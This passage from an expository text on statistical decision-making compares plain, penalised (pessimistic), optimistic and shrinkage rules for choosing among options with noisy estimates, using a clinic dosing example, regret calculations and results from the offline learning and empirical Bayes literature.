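The plain rule still works here because the number of trials grows with the number of rivals. The lowest of m averages is roughly √(2 ln m / m) below its true cost. This error shrinks to zero as m grows, while the gap between the options stays at 1. With 1,000 rivals and only one trial each, the plain rule's average regret is 0.5, and the penalised rule with λ = √2 reduces it to about 0.02. But λ = 2 gives 0.49, because the penalty is large enough to rule out the rivals even when their true costs are lower.

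### An option with hardly any records

The plain rule's regret can also stay above a fixed level no matter how much data there is. Chen and colleagues show this with two options whose true costs, converted from rewards, are 0 and 1, again with normal noise of standard deviation 1. Of the N records, N − 1 are for the option with cost 0 and one is for the option with cost 1.

The average for the cheaper option is above 0 half the time, and the single result for the more expensive option is below 0 at least 15% of the time. These events are independent, so both happen at least 7.5% of the time, and the plain rule then picks the more expensive option. The rule's expected regret is therefore at least 0.075 for every N. As N grows, the exact figure falls from 0.24 at N = 2 towards 0.159, the chance that the single result is below 0.

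With an accepted chance of error δ of 0.05 and N = 101, Chen and colleagues' formula gives widths of 0.32 for the cheaper option and 3.19 for the more expensive one. Expected regret drops from 0.16 to about 0.00006. More data would not reduce it to zero, because the more expensive option's single result could still be low enough to overcome a fixed penalty. For regret to approach zero, the width must grow slowly with N, for example by setting δ = 1/N.

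The same thing happens at the clinic if doctors stop prescribing 50 mg after 16 patients but keep prescribing 35 mg. The true costs are still 11 and 8 points, the errors are normal and unbiased, and the width is two standard errors.

| Records on 35 mg | Records on 50 mg | Plain rule's regret | Penalised rule's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 16 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| 4,000 | 16 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| Unlimited | 16 | 0.82 | 0.01 |

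Even perfect knowledge of the 35 mg dose hardly helps the plain rule, because nearly all the error is in the estimate for the other dose, which is based on 16 patients. The penalised rule benefits more from additional records on 35 mg, because they reduce the penalty on that dose.

In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) construct a more extreme version with N records and N³ options. Each record has a 91% chance of concerning the best option, and the other options share the remaining 9% equally. With 500 records there are 125 million options, and about 45 of the records concern options other than the best, nearly always a different one each time.

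Suppose the best option always costs 0.4, while each rival costs either 0.37 or 1 with equal probability, which averages 0.685. The plain rule picks a rival if any of those 45 or so results is 0.37, which is practically certain. Its regret is therefore about 0.285, even though more than nine tenths of the data are about the best option and give its cost exactly.

For an option with n records among K options, Rashidinejad and colleagues use a penalty of √(ln(2K/δ)/(2n)), with δ = 1/N. The best option's estimate plus penalty is then about 0.57, compared with at least 3.9 for any rival with one record. An untried option has a total of 2, because it gets the worst possible estimate, 1, and a penalty of 1. The penalised rule therefore picks the best option.

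Both constructions keep the rivals poorly measured as the data grow. Chen and colleagues fix the number of trials at one, and Rashidinejad and colleagues add options faster than records. If the clinic's doctors kept giving 50 mg to one patient in 26, then 416,000 records would include 16,000 on that dose. The standard error for that dose would be about 0.16 points, and the plain rule would almost never choose wrongly. The plain rule keeps failing as data grow only if some options stay poorly measured, as when doctors abandon a treatment early or new products keep arriving.

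### Choosing the option with the most records

In some of these problems a simpler rule does better still. The decision maker can ignore the recorded costs and choose the option with the most records, which amounts to copying whoever made the earlier decisions. Let p be the chance that a record concerns the best option. If p is above one half and costs lie between 0 and 1, Rashidinejad and colleagues show that this rule's expected regret is at most

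(4p(1 − p))^(N/2)

The rule can fail only if the best option has no more than half the records, which becomes exponentially unlikely as N grows. With p = 0.6, the bound on this probability is 0.13 for 100 records and 0.0003 for 400. The penalised rule's guaranteed bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, apart from a logarithmic factor, so quadrupling the records roughly halves it.

The condition on p is essential. At the clinic, 400 of the 416 patients took 35 mg, so copying the doctors gives the right dose only if 35 mg is better. If 50 mg were better, more records of the same kind would make the wrong choice more certain. The recorded costs cannot correct this error because the rule does not use them.

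The penalised rule lies between this rule and the plain one. Its width is √(L/n), where n is again an option's number of records. When L is near zero, the choice depends almost entirely on the estimates, as under the plain rule. When L is very large, it depends almost entirely on the widths, so the penalised rule picks the option with the most records, which has the smallest width.

No single choice of L gives the best rate in every case. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider one problem in which the best option receives two thirds of the records and another in which it receives one sixth. In the first, regret is exponentially small only if L grows like a power of N. In the second, regret is at least of order √(L/N), so with such a large L, regret shrinks more slowly than 1/√N.

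However, the loss they prove in the first problem is too small to notice in practice. With δ = 1/N, their lower bound on the penalised rule's regret is of order 1/N¹⁷, ignoring logarithmic factors. For large N, that is still larger than an exponentially small number. The true regret may be higher.

The advantage of copying also disappears, in the worst case, when the decision depends on the circumstances. Suppose there are N records and one patient in N is of a certain kind. There is about a 37% chance that no record concerns such a patient, and under any rule the choice for that kind is then a guess. This alone adds regret of order 1/N on average, so no rule can have exponentially small regret in every such problem. For two or more kinds of patients, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the penalised rule achieves the best possible worst-case rate, up to logarithmic factors, however often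 the records follow the best policy.

### A constant cost against a variable one

An option can also have a reliable estimate because its cost hardly varies. Maurer and Pontil compare two options, each observed n times. The first always costs ½. The second costs 0 or 1 and averages ½ + ε, so it is slightly worse. The plain rule picks the second option whenever its observed average is below ½.

For any fixed ε, the chance of this shrinks exponentially with n. But smaller gaps are harder to detect, and the gap with the largest expected regret shrinks as n grows. The formula for two options with normal errors gives the plain rule a largest expected regret of about 0.085/√n. This is 0.0085 with 100 observations, at a gap of 0.0375, and 0.00085 with 10,000 observations, at a gap of 0.00375.

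Sample variance penalisation adds λ standard errors to each average, so the constant option gets no penalty. In this case, with high probability, the penalised rule's regret shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n.

The constants in this guarantee are large. For two options and 95% confidence, their general theorem gives a limit of about 156/(n − 1), which is uninformative until n is above 157, though they note that a finite set of options allows better constants. The guarantee also holds only with high probability. If λ stays at 2.5, the largest expected regret still shrinks like 1/√n, although it is more than 200 times smaller than the plain rule's. To make expected regret shrink like 1/n, λ has to increase slowly with n.

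In the example, the less variable option also has the lower cost. If the more variable option had the lower cost, by 0.0375, then with 100 observations and λ = 2.5 the penalised rule would have an expected regret of about 0.036, compared with 0.0085 for the plain rule. Maurer and Pontil acknowledge that the penalty does worse when better options have more variable losses, but call this "a somewhat unnatural situation". They argue that if the noise comes from many independent sources, none of which matters much alone, the best option's loss should vary little. This argument may apply to a formula for predicting house prices, but it is no reason to expect the best drug dose to have the least variable results.

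Their experiment does not rely on such a link. They generated 500 options at a time, drawing each option's average loss at random between 0.25 and 0.75 and its standard deviation independently between 0 and 0.25. They compared the plain rule with a penalty of λ = 2.5 for samples of 10 to 500 observations, averaging over 10,000 sets of options. The penalised rule had lower regret, but the improvement was small compared with the best option's loss of about 0.25.

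The penalty helps here because there are so many options, even though variable options are no worse on average. With 100 observations, the most variable options have a standard error of 0.025, and about 25 of the 500 options have a true loss within 0.025 of the bottom of the range. The option with the lowest estimate therefore tends to be a variable one whose estimate is too low by chance. Some of the good options usually have little variance, so the penalised rule can avoid the variable ones with little increase in true loss.

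### A good option with a reliable estimate

Each of these problems has a good option with a reliable estimate, because its cost is known, it has many records or its cost varies little. The other options are numerous or poorly measured, so one of them can easily look cheaper by luck.

The penalised rule's bound is small if just one good option has many records. Xiao and colleagues' guarantee for the plain rule also requires many records for every option worse than that one. In their simulations with 100 options, the penalised rule also does better when the records concentrate on a good option.

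Jiang and Xie give an example with three options in which the plain rule picks a poor option that looks good by chance. The penalised rule also misses the best option, but the one it picks has limited regret.

Records of this kind arise when earlier decision-makers mostly chose well. Sentenac and colleagues call the clearest examples expert data sets. If past doctors mostly chose well, their preference for 35 mg suggests that the dose is good, and it also supplies the records that make the dose's estimate reliable. The penalised rule benefits from both, although its formula uses only the second.

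## Problems in which the penalty does not help or does harm

When the best option has few records, the penalty makes the decision maker less likely to choose it. A decision maker who doesn't know whether the best option has few records needs a standard for comparing the rules across all the possibilities, and which rule is best depends on the standard.

### Worst-case regret hardly separates the rules

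Xiao and colleagues study rules that add a multiple of 1/√n to each option's estimated cost, where n is the option's number of records. A positive multiple gives the penalised rule, a negative one the optimistic rule UCB, and zero the plain rule. For k options with true costs between 0 and 1 and noise with a standard deviation of about 1, they prove two results:

- Every rule has a worst-case regret of at least a constant times 1/√m, where m is the number of records for the option with the fewest.
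- All of these rules have a worst-case regret of at most 12√(ln(k/δ)/m), as long as the multiple is no larger than √(2 ln(k/δ)) in either direction. Here δ is a number computed from k and m.

The lower limit exists because the option with the fewest records might be slightly better or slightly worse than the others, and no formula can replace the missing data. The upper limit holds because each estimate is probably within one width of the true cost. Moving an estimate by up to another width leaves it within two, so the chosen option can cost at most four of the largest widths more than the best one. The upper limit also holds if a rule adds the width for some options and subtracts it for others.

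By this standard, the penalised rule, its opposite and the plain rule are equally good, apart from constants and logarithms. But the constants matter, because with two options the upper limit is above 1, and therefore uninformative, until m reaches 209.

An exact calculation for a simple case shows how much the limits leave out. Suppose one option has a known cost, the other has an unbiased estimate with a normal error, and their true costs can differ by any amount. The table gives the largest expected regret from each kind of mistake, in standard errors of the noisy estimate.

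| Penalty on the noisy option, in standard errors | Largest regret when the noisy option is dearer | Largest regret when it is cheaper | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.033 | 0.51 | 15 |
| 1.645 | 0.008 | 0.84 | 102 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 1.05 | 319 |

The plain rule's worst-case regret is 0.17 standard errors, the lowest that any rule can achieve here. Adding a penalty of two standard errors to the estimated cost makes that regret six times as large, and so does subtracting two standard errors from the estimated cost. If the clinic knew the cost of 35 mg exactly, the penalty would raise its worst-case regret from about 0.85 points to about 5.3.

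*Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples* (Jörg Stoye, 2009) derives exact minimax-regret rules for choosing between two treatments. These rules are often close to picking the treatment that did better in the sample, though they can differ noticeably for small samples and some study designs.

### The penalised rule as a significance test

The penalised rule picks a noisy option over one of known cost only if the noisy option's estimate is lower by more than the penalty. This is a one-sided *significance test*, which keeps the known option unless the noisy one's apparent advantage would be unlikely to arise by chance. A penalty of 1.645 standard errors corresponds to the customary 5% level, and two standard errors to 2.3%.

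The last column of the table shows how heavily a decision maker would have to weight regret from wrongly adopting the new option, relative to regret from wrongly rejecting it, to justify such a test. With equal weights, minimising the larger of the two regrets leads to no penalty. The 5% test requires treating a point of regret from wrongly adopting the option as 102 times as bad as a point from wrongly rejecting it. Aleksey Tetenov analysed asymmetric criteria of this kind in a 2012 article, *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*.

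Some asymmetry may be reasonable. A hospital that switches treatments has to retrain staff, and patients may blame a doctor more for harm from a new drug than from an old one. But the hospital can include such costs in the estimates directly, and few people would defend a factor of 102. In 2016, Manski and Tetenov criticised the conventions of hypothesis testing along similar lines and proposed choosing sample sizes to limit regret, as they do in their calculation for the melanoma trial.

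When both costs are uncertain, the penalised rule is less like a significance test. The clinic's widths differ by 8 points, and the difference between its two estimates has a standard error of 5.1, so it picks 50 mg only if that dose appears better by about 1.6 standard errors. This threshold is close to that of a 5% test, but the rule protects the treatment with the more reliable estimate, which may not be the established one that a test would protect. If a new drug had gone through a large trial and the old one had never been studied properly, the penalty would favour the new drug.

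### No rule is nearly best on every problem

A rule's worst-case regret depends only on the problem where its regret is highest. A more demanding standard compares the rule, on each problem separately, with the rule that does best there. A rule that always chooses 35 mg has zero regret whenever 35 mg is better, so the comparison must exclude rules that ignore the data. Xiao and colleagues therefore admit only rules whose worst-case regret is within a fixed multiple of the smallest possible.

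No rule stays within a constant factor of this benchmark on every problem. The proof uses two mirror-image problems. For example, suppose two options have 16 records each and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. In problem A, option 1 costs 0 and option 2 costs 1. In problem B, the costs are swapped.

1. Consider a rule that leans towards option 1 and picks it unless its estimate is more than 0.5 higher. Its worst-case regret is about four times the smallest possible. In problem A, its expected regret is only 0.00001.
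2. A rule that leans equally far towards option 2 has the same regret of 0.00001 in problem B. The benchmark is therefore at most 0.00001 in both problems.
3. The plain rule has an expected regret of 0.0023 in each. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on how well data can distinguish two hypotheses, no rule can do better than 0.0023 in both.
4. Every rule therefore has at least one problem in which its regret is more than 200 times the benchmark.

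The ratio grows without limit as records accumulate. With 100 records for each option and a lean of 0.2, it exceeds 70,000, but the plain rule's regret is below one in a trillion, so the difference would be too small to notice. The conclusion that every rule suffers "arbitrarily larger regret" in some problem therefore holds only in relative terms.

The harm from leaning the wrong way is easier to notice. With 16 records, the rule that leans towards option 1 lowers regret by 0.0023 in problem A but raises it by 0.076 in problem B.

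### How often the penalty wins

Xiao and colleagues simulated choices between two options, one with 10 records and the other with 5, or one with 100 and the other with 10, and varied the gap in average reward from −1 to 1. The penalised rule did best in half of the cases and the optimistic rule in the other half. This has to happen with two options, because the penalised rule favours the option with more records, the optimistic rule favours the one with fewer, and each does best when the option it favours is the better one. The plain rule comes second each time.

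Counting how often a rule wins ignores how much it wins by. In the earlier example, where 50 mg is equally likely to have a higher or lower cost than 35 mg, the penalised rule also wins half the time, but its average regret is higher than the plain rule's.

Xiao and colleagues found that as the number of options grew, the share of problems in which the penalised rule did best quickly approached 100%. They spread the average rewards roughly evenly between 0.25 and 0.75 and gave 100 records each to a randomly chosen half or quarter of the options, and fewer to the rest.

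They explain this by comparing the rules' regret bounds. Suppose that a random subset of the options has unlimited records and the others have one each. The optimistic rule can have the better bound only if the well-documented options are exactly the worst ones. With ten options, five of them well documented, only one of the 252 possible subsets meets this condition. In nearly every other case, a fairly good option is well documented, and the penalised rule can find it.

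This result depends on the subset being chosen at random. Real records are rarely random, since people usually have reasons for trying some options more than others. If they mostly chose well, the penalised rule should do even better than in the simulation. But a new treatment may have few records because it is new, and new treatments may on average be better than those they replace.

Xiao and colleagues also simulated 100 options whose average rewards were 0.01 apart and gave the best option only one record in 10,000. The optimistic rule did better than the other two rules, both in this simulation and in one where the ten best options had all hardly been tried. Any rule that avoids those ten options loses at least 0.1, because the best of the remaining 90 is 0.1 worse than the best overall. When only the best option lacks records, a rule that avoids it can lose as little as 0.01.

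### A criterion that favours the penalty

People who dislike uncertainty for its own sake have a reason to use the penalised rule whatever its regret. Xiao and colleagues look instead for a justification based on regret. They divide the regret in each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best option's cost, which they define as the smallest typical error a good estimator could achieve if it already knew which option was best. A large regret then counts for less when the best option has few records.

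This changes the ranking in the clinic example. A normally distributed error has an average size of about 0.8 standard errors, which is 0.8 points for 35 mg and 4 points for 50 mg. Suppose the true costs of the two doses differ by 3 points, in either direction.

| Cheaper dose | Rule | Expected regret | Regret divided by typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 mg | Plain | 0.83 | 1.05 |
| 35 mg | Penalised | 0.05 | 0.06 |
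| 50 mg | Plain | 0.83 | 0.21 |
| 50 mg | Penalised | 2.51 | 0.63 |

The plain rule's larger regret is 0.83 and the penalised rule's is 2.51, so the plain rule is better by that measure. After the division, the figures are 1.05 and 0.63, and the penalised rule is better. The contrast grows with more records on 35 mg. With 40,000 records, the typical error for that dose is 0.08 points, but the plain rule still has a regret of 0.82, about ten times the error.

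Xiao and colleagues prove that the penalised rule's weighted regret is at most a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the total number of records. The plain and optimistic rules have no such limit. The penalised rule's limit is consistent with the earlier bound of twice the best option's penalty, which is also small when the best option's estimate is reliable.

The weighting may not be a good reason to use the penalty, because a patient who gets the worse dose loses 3 points however hard it was to estimate the cost of the better one. Xiao and colleagues themselves present the result as a characterisation of pessimism, in which the penalty helps when the data are good enough to predict the best option's value, but a clinic that doesn't know which dose is best cannot check whether its data meet that condition.

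### Uncertain options also have upside

A decision maker who has a prior can update it with the data to get a *posterior*, a probability distribution over the true costs. Petrik and colleagues show that choosing the option with the lowest posterior mean cost then minimises expected regret, because minimising average cost also minimises average regret. Penalising the posterior's spread therefore cannot lower expected regret and may raise it.

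Petrik and colleagues' own measure is a high quantile of regret, such as the level that regret exceeds only 10% of the time. This quantile does depend on how uncertain the options are, but they argue that penalising uncertainty usually increases it. An option whose cost is uncertain may turn out to be much cheaper than expected, and someone who avoids it risks missing that saving.

In their example, one option has a known cost, which we can set at 0. The others have independent normal posteriors with the same standard deviation σ, and their mean cost is lower than the known one by β standard deviations, where β is the multiplier in the penalty. Every option then has the same total, and the tie goes to the known option. With ten uncertain options, σ = 1 and β = 2, the results are:

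| Choice | Expected regret | Level that regret exceeds 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Known option (penalised rule) | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| One of the ten uncertain options (plain rule) | 1.5 | 3.0 |

The known option has no downside, but one of the ten others is almost certain to be much cheaper.

The theorem in the paper gives a lower bound on the penalised rule's regret and an upper bound on the plain rule's. The difference between them is at least

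(β + κₗ − √2 κᵤ) × σ

where κᵤ = √(2 ln(k/δ)) for k options and an accepted probability δ, and κₗ is a similar but smaller number. For the eleven options in the example, this difference is positive only if β is above about 2.3. The exact figures show that the penalty already does harm at β = 2.

A small penalty can still help by this measure. If the ten uncertain options were on average only 0.5 cheaper than the known one, the 10% level would be 2.8 for the known option and still 3.0 for an uncertain one. But expected regret would be lower for the uncertain option, at 1.5 against 2.0.

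Petrik and colleagues also ran simulations on artificial problems, in which the plain rule clearly beat a published version of the penalised rule. That version uses a very large multiplier on the posterior standard deviation, about 7.6 in the problem with five options and 24 in those with fifty, but they report that no multiplier they tried made the penalised rule better than the plain one. Their own method, which did best, hedges by choosing between options at random, with probabilities that minimise an upper bound on the regret quantile.

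The penalty is appropriate when the goal is to limit the cost itself rather than the regret. If the posteriors are normal, each option has a 90% probability of costing less than its posterior mean plus 1.28 standard deviations, so someone who wants the lowest such limit should choose the option with the smallest sum. The uncertain options in the example are still better by this measure, because −2 + 1.28 is less than 0.

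None of this justifies applying the plain rule to raw averages. In the earlier example with ten noisy rivals, the lowest average was a poor guide because it was not a posterior mean.

### Smooth decisions with plenty of data

Many decisions are quantities, such as how many newspapers to order, and a small error in the quantity adds little to the cost. The plain rule for these problems is to choose the quantity with the lowest average cost over past observations. *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (Lam, 2021) shows that, with enough data, a penalty can't improve on this rule to first order.

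Suppose a newsvendor's expected cost rises above its minimum by 0.02 times the squared distance from the best order. If the plain rule's order is unbiased with a standard error of 5 papers, its expected regret is 0.02 × 25 = 0.5. A penalty that lowers the order by 3 papers raises the expected regret to 0.02 × (25 + 9) = 0.68. The shift helps when the plain order is too high and hurts when it is too low. These effects cancel on average, leaving the 0.02 × 9 = 0.18 that the shift itself adds.

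For n observations and a penalty of weight λ, there are three possibilities as n grows:

- If λ shrinks faster than 1/√n, the push becomes negligible compared with the random error, and the two rules have the same regret to first order.
- If λ shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, the push dominates and regret is of a larger order than the plain rule's.
- If λ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, regret gains a positive term from the push and a random term that averages zero. It is then both higher on average and more variable.

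Lam states the result in terms of *second-order stochastic dominance*. In the limit, the plain rule has lower expected regret and a lower expected value of any increasing function of regret that penalises large losses more than proportionally. The theorem covers several kinds of robust optimisation, including one that approximately adds a multiple of the standard deviation of the costs, as sample variance penalisation does.

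A suitable penalty can improve the average accuracy of a regression even with large samples, which seems to conflict with this result. Lam explains that the improvement is real but of order 1/n², whereas regret is of order 1/n. With ten times the data, regret falls to a tenth and the improvement to a hundredth. The penalty also adds variability of order 1/n^(3/2), which is larger than the average improvement.

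Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, address a different concern, that future demand may not follow the same distribution as past demand. They look for the decision that minimises the largest regret over all distributions within a certain distance of the data. In smooth problems where the plain rule has a unique solution, this decision matches the plain solution to first order when the distance is small, whereas minimising the worst-case *cost* over the same distributions usually changes the decision to first order. If the cost is a strictly convex quadratic function of the decision, and under certain ways of measuring the distance, the plain solution minimises worst-case regret exactly, at any distance.

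When these conditions fail, the plain rule can be improved, but not necessarily by being more cautious. In Fiechtner and Blanchet's example, a newsvendor buys papers for 0.1 and sells them for 2. Past demand averages about 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and the allowed distance is large enough to shift demand by 10 papers every day.

| Goal | Order | Lowest expected profit | Largest regret |
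|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average cost (plain rule) | 116.6 | 167.36 | 6.04 |
| Lowest worst-case cost | 111.5 | 167.57 | 8.79 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 125.5 | 166.55 | 3.07 |

Guarding against the worst-case cost improves the outcome in the worst case by 0.21 but raises the largest regret by 2.75. An unsold newspaper loses only 0.1 while a missed sale loses 1.9, so ordering more limits regret.

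These results are consistent with the examples in which the plain rule loses. In those examples, the decision maker picks from a list of separate options, and a small error in an estimate can lead to choosing a much worse one. Some options also stay poorly measured, or the number of options grows with the data. Lam's theorem assumes a fixed number of decision variables, and in its setting the same observations inform every decision. For example, a newsvendor can work out from yesterday's demand what any order would have earned, whereas a doctor cannot tell from a patient's result on 35 mg what 50 mg would have done. Even Maurer and Pontil's example, in which both options have equally many observations, falls outside the theorem because the decision maker cannot choose anything between the two options.

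### When the choice is repeated

The examples so far involve a single choice. Suppose the clinic now has to treat 1,000 more patients, and that 50 mg is again equally likely to be 3 points worse or 3 points better per patient. If the clinic commits to one dose for everyone, its total regret averages about 830 points under the plain rule and 1,280 under the penalised rule. If it gives the first 100 patients 50 mg and then uses the plain rule with all the records for the other 900, the average falls to about 360 points. The trial itself accounts for 300 points of regret if 50 mg is the worse dose.

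Updating the penalised rule after each patient doesn't solve this. Once the clinic picks 35 mg, it gathers more records on 35 mg and none on 50 mg, so the estimate and penalty for 50 mg stay where they are. Sentenac and colleagues use this to prove that in the worst case, the penalised rule's total regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of choices. The optimistic rule's total grows only with the square root of that number. For the clinic's 400 and 16 records, their formulas give the following totals, in multiples of the noise's standard deviation and without constants or logarithms:

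| Further choices | Penalised rule | Optimistic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 416 | 104 | 29 |
| 41,600 | 10,400 | 288 |

For a single choice, worst-case regret again does not distinguish the rules, so Sentenac and colleagues also measure how much worse a rule does than the people who made the earlier decisions. On this measure, the clinic's limit for one choice is about 0.06 for the penalised rule and 0.25 for the optimistic one. The penalised rule is safer because it rarely departs from common practice without good evidence. Its advantage shrinks as the number of choices grows, and it has no advantage if the records are spread evenly over the options.

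The width should therefore count against an option when few choices remain and in its favour when many do. Sentenac and colleagues propose a method that switches automatically. It keeps a budget for experiments, based on how far their results could fall short of a safe level computed from the old data. It follows the optimistic rule while the budget is positive and the penalised rule otherwise. Every remaining round adds to the budget, so a longer horizon allows earlier experiments. If the number of rounds is unknown, the method starts by assuming two and doubles that number each time the assumed rounds run out.

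A parameter α sets the size of the budget. At α = 0, the method is the penalised rule, and for large α it behaves like the optimistic one. When the horizon is known, the bound on its loss relative to the earlier decision-makers is about 1 + α times the bound for the penalised rule. Its regret bound exceeds that of the optimistic rule by a term proportional to 1/α. In the experiments, values of α between 0.1 and 1 worked best.

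## Shrinking estimates towards a prior instead of penalising them

A penalty raises a noisy option's estimated cost, whether the estimate is high or low. But chance can make an estimate too high as easily as too low, so a correction should sometimes lower it. Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimiser's curse does this. The decision maker states a prior for the true costs, combines it with the estimates by Bayes' rule, and picks the option with the lowest posterior mean cost.

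### A weighted average of estimate and prior

Suppose the prior for an option's true cost is normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the estimate μ̂ is normal around the true cost with standard error σ. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density at a possible true cost μ is proportional to

exp(−(μ − m)²/(2τ²)) × exp(−(μ̂ − μ)²/(2σ²))

The exponent is quadratic in μ, so the posterior is also normal and its mean is at its peak. At the peak the derivative of the exponent is zero, which gives (μ − m)/τ² = (μ̂ − μ)/σ². Solving for μ,

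posterior mean = B × μ̂ + (1 − B) × m, where B = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

This is shrinkage. A precise estimate has a weight B close to 1 and hardly moves, while a very noisy one has a weight close to 0 and moves nearly all the way to the prior mean.

Suppose the clinic's prior for any dose has a mean of 9 points and a standard deviation of 3. The estimate for 35 mg, 7 points with a standard error of 1, gets a weight of 9/10 and becomes 7.2. The estimate for 50 mg, 5 points with a standard error of 5, gets a weight of 9/34 and becomes 7.9. Shrinkage therefore leads to choosing 35 mg, as the penalty did. But if the 16 patients on 50 mg had averaged 15 points, shrinkage would have lowered the estimate to 10.6, while the penalty of 13 points would have raised it to 28.

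If all options have the same prior and the same standard error, they have the same B, so shrinkage leaves their order unchanged. Like the penalty, it can then improve the forecast but not the choice.

### Why it works if the prior is right

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* gives a short proof of two results. M(i) is the posterior mean cost of option i, and î is the option with the lowest M.

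1. Once the data are in, î is fixed, and the average true cost of any option i, given the data, is M(i). So the average true cost of the chosen option is M(î).
2. The decision maker who forecasts M(î) is therefore right on average for every data set, and so right on average overall. Expected disappointment is zero.
3. Suppose another rule would pick option j from the same data. Its average true cost is M(j), which is at least M(î).
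4. Averaging over data sets, no rule has a lower average cost than choosing by posterior means, and so none has lower average regret.

The proof doesn't require normal distributions or independent errors. Step 2 holds however the option is chosen from the same data, so an analyst who chooses by the plain rule and then reports the posterior mean has no expected disappointment, but may have more regret.

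Choosing the option with the lowest posterior mean cost does not bring back the optimiser's curse, though a commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* argued that it should, because the adjusted figures are still estimates. Posterior means are right on average given the data, and the choice depends only on the data, so the chosen option's posterior mean is also right on average. Raw estimates are instead right on average given the true costs, which nobody knows when choosing. The guarantee for posterior means is an average over problems drawn from the prior, so expected disappointment can still be positive for a particular set of true costs.

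### One exact and one noisy option

In the following example, two options have true costs drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The decision maker measures option A exactly and option B with normal noise of standard deviation 2. Shrinkage gives B's estimate X a weight of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2.

The plain rule, the penalised rule and shrinkage all pick B when kX + c is below A's cost. For the plain rule, k = 1 and c = 0. For the penalised rule, k = 1 and c is the penalty, and for shrinkage, k = 0.2 and c = 0. Let S be kX minus A's cost, with standard deviation s, and let T be B's true cost minus A's. Then:

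1. S and T are jointly normal with mean zero, so the average of T for a given S is S × Cov(S, T)/s².
2. The rule picks B when S is below −c. The average of S over these cases, counting all others as zero, is −s × φ(c/s), where φ is again the height of the standard normal curve.
3. A's cost averages zero, and picking B changes the cost by T. The average cost of the chosen option is therefore −(Cov(S, T)/s) × φ(c/s).
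4. The cheaper of the two options costs −1/√π, or −0.564, on average. So

average regret = 0.564 − (Cov(S, T)/s) × φ(c/s)

Here Cov(S, T) is k + 1 and s² is 5k² + 1. For the plain rule (k = 1), these are 2 and 6, and average regret is 0.238. For shrinkage (k = 0.2), both are 1.2, and average regret is 0.127. Adding a penalty of one noise standard deviation (c = 2) to the plain rule raises its average regret to 0.331.

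The penalty c appears only in φ(c/s), which is largest at c = 0, so any constant penalty or discount on B increases average regret. The same penalty does lower expected disappointment, from 0.65 to 0.47, because the decision maker picks the noisy option less often.

Shrinkage does better because it adds −0.8X to B's estimate, X. This is a penalty of 2.4 if the estimate is −3, but a discount of 2.4 if it is 3. If B's estimate is 3 and A costs 1, shrinkage lowers B's estimate to 0.6 and picks B, whereas the plain and penalised rules pick A. A constant penalty corrects low estimates but makes high ones worse, and with a single noisy option, low and high estimates are equally common.

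Even ignoring the measurement of B entirely (k = 0) beats the plain rule here. The decision maker then picks B whenever A costs more than the prior mean, and average regret is 0.165.

### Ten noisy options

Suppose the choice is now between A and ten options like B. The estimates for those ten have a standard deviation of √5, so the lowest averages −1.54 × √5 = −3.44. The true cost of that option averages 0.2 × −3.44 = −0.69, so its estimate is too low by about 2.75 on average, or 1.38 noise standard deviations.

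Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, simulated ten treatments with the same prior and noise. In 500 runs he picked one at random, and in another 500 he picked the one with the highest observed mean. For each set, he then fitted a line predicting the true mean from the observed one. The slope was 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners. The right correction for a given estimate therefore does not depend on whether it won, and winners need a larger correction only because their estimates are more extreme.

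The lowest of ten estimates is above the prior mean only about once in a thousand times, so shrinkage nearly always makes the leading noisy option look worse. A constant penalty now has a similar effect. Numerical integration gives these average regrets:

| Rule | One noisy option | Ten noisy options |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Penalty of 1 noise standard deviation | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Penalty of 1.38 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
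| Penalty of 2 | 0.48 | 1.04 |
| Shrinkage | 0.13 | 0.74 |

With ten options, a penalty of one standard deviation achieves a little over half as much improvement as shrinkage. This is close to the best constant penalty. A penalty of 1.38 matches the average over-optimism but is slightly too large. The correction needed is 1.6 when the lowest estimate is −2 and 4 when it is −5. At −5 the noisy option is usually chosen anyway, so the size of the penalty matters more for moderately low estimates, which need a smaller correction.

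Shrinkage also needs no adjustment for the number of options, whereas the best penalty rises from zero to about one standard deviation as the number of noisy options increases from one to ten.

### Where the prior comes from

The simplest source for the prior is experience with similar decisions, such as the final costs of past projects. When there are many options, the estimates also contain information about the prior. If they vary much more than their standard errors can explain, the true costs must vary too.

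A *hierarchical model* treats the prior's own mean or spread as unknown. In *Bayes Estimates for the Linear Model*, Lindley and Smith (1972) obtained estimates that move towards the average of all the options, with the most extreme estimates moving furthest. Smith and Winkler's version moves each estimate towards a combination of that average and a prior mean fixed in advance.

*Empirical Bayes* methods estimate the prior from the data and then use it as if it were known. *Shrink Responsibly* (Hull and Kolesár, 2026) applies them to schools in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, estimating how much each of 172 elementary school-grades (one grade at one school) raises test scores. The estimates have a standard deviation of 0.121 and an average standard error of 0.052. If every school-grade had that standard error, the true effects would have a variance of 0.121² − 0.052², and B would be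 about 0.82. The estimates for the 90 middle school-grades have a standard deviation of 0.153 and an average standard error of 0.035. The same calculation gives a B of about 0.95, so shrinkage would change these estimates much less.

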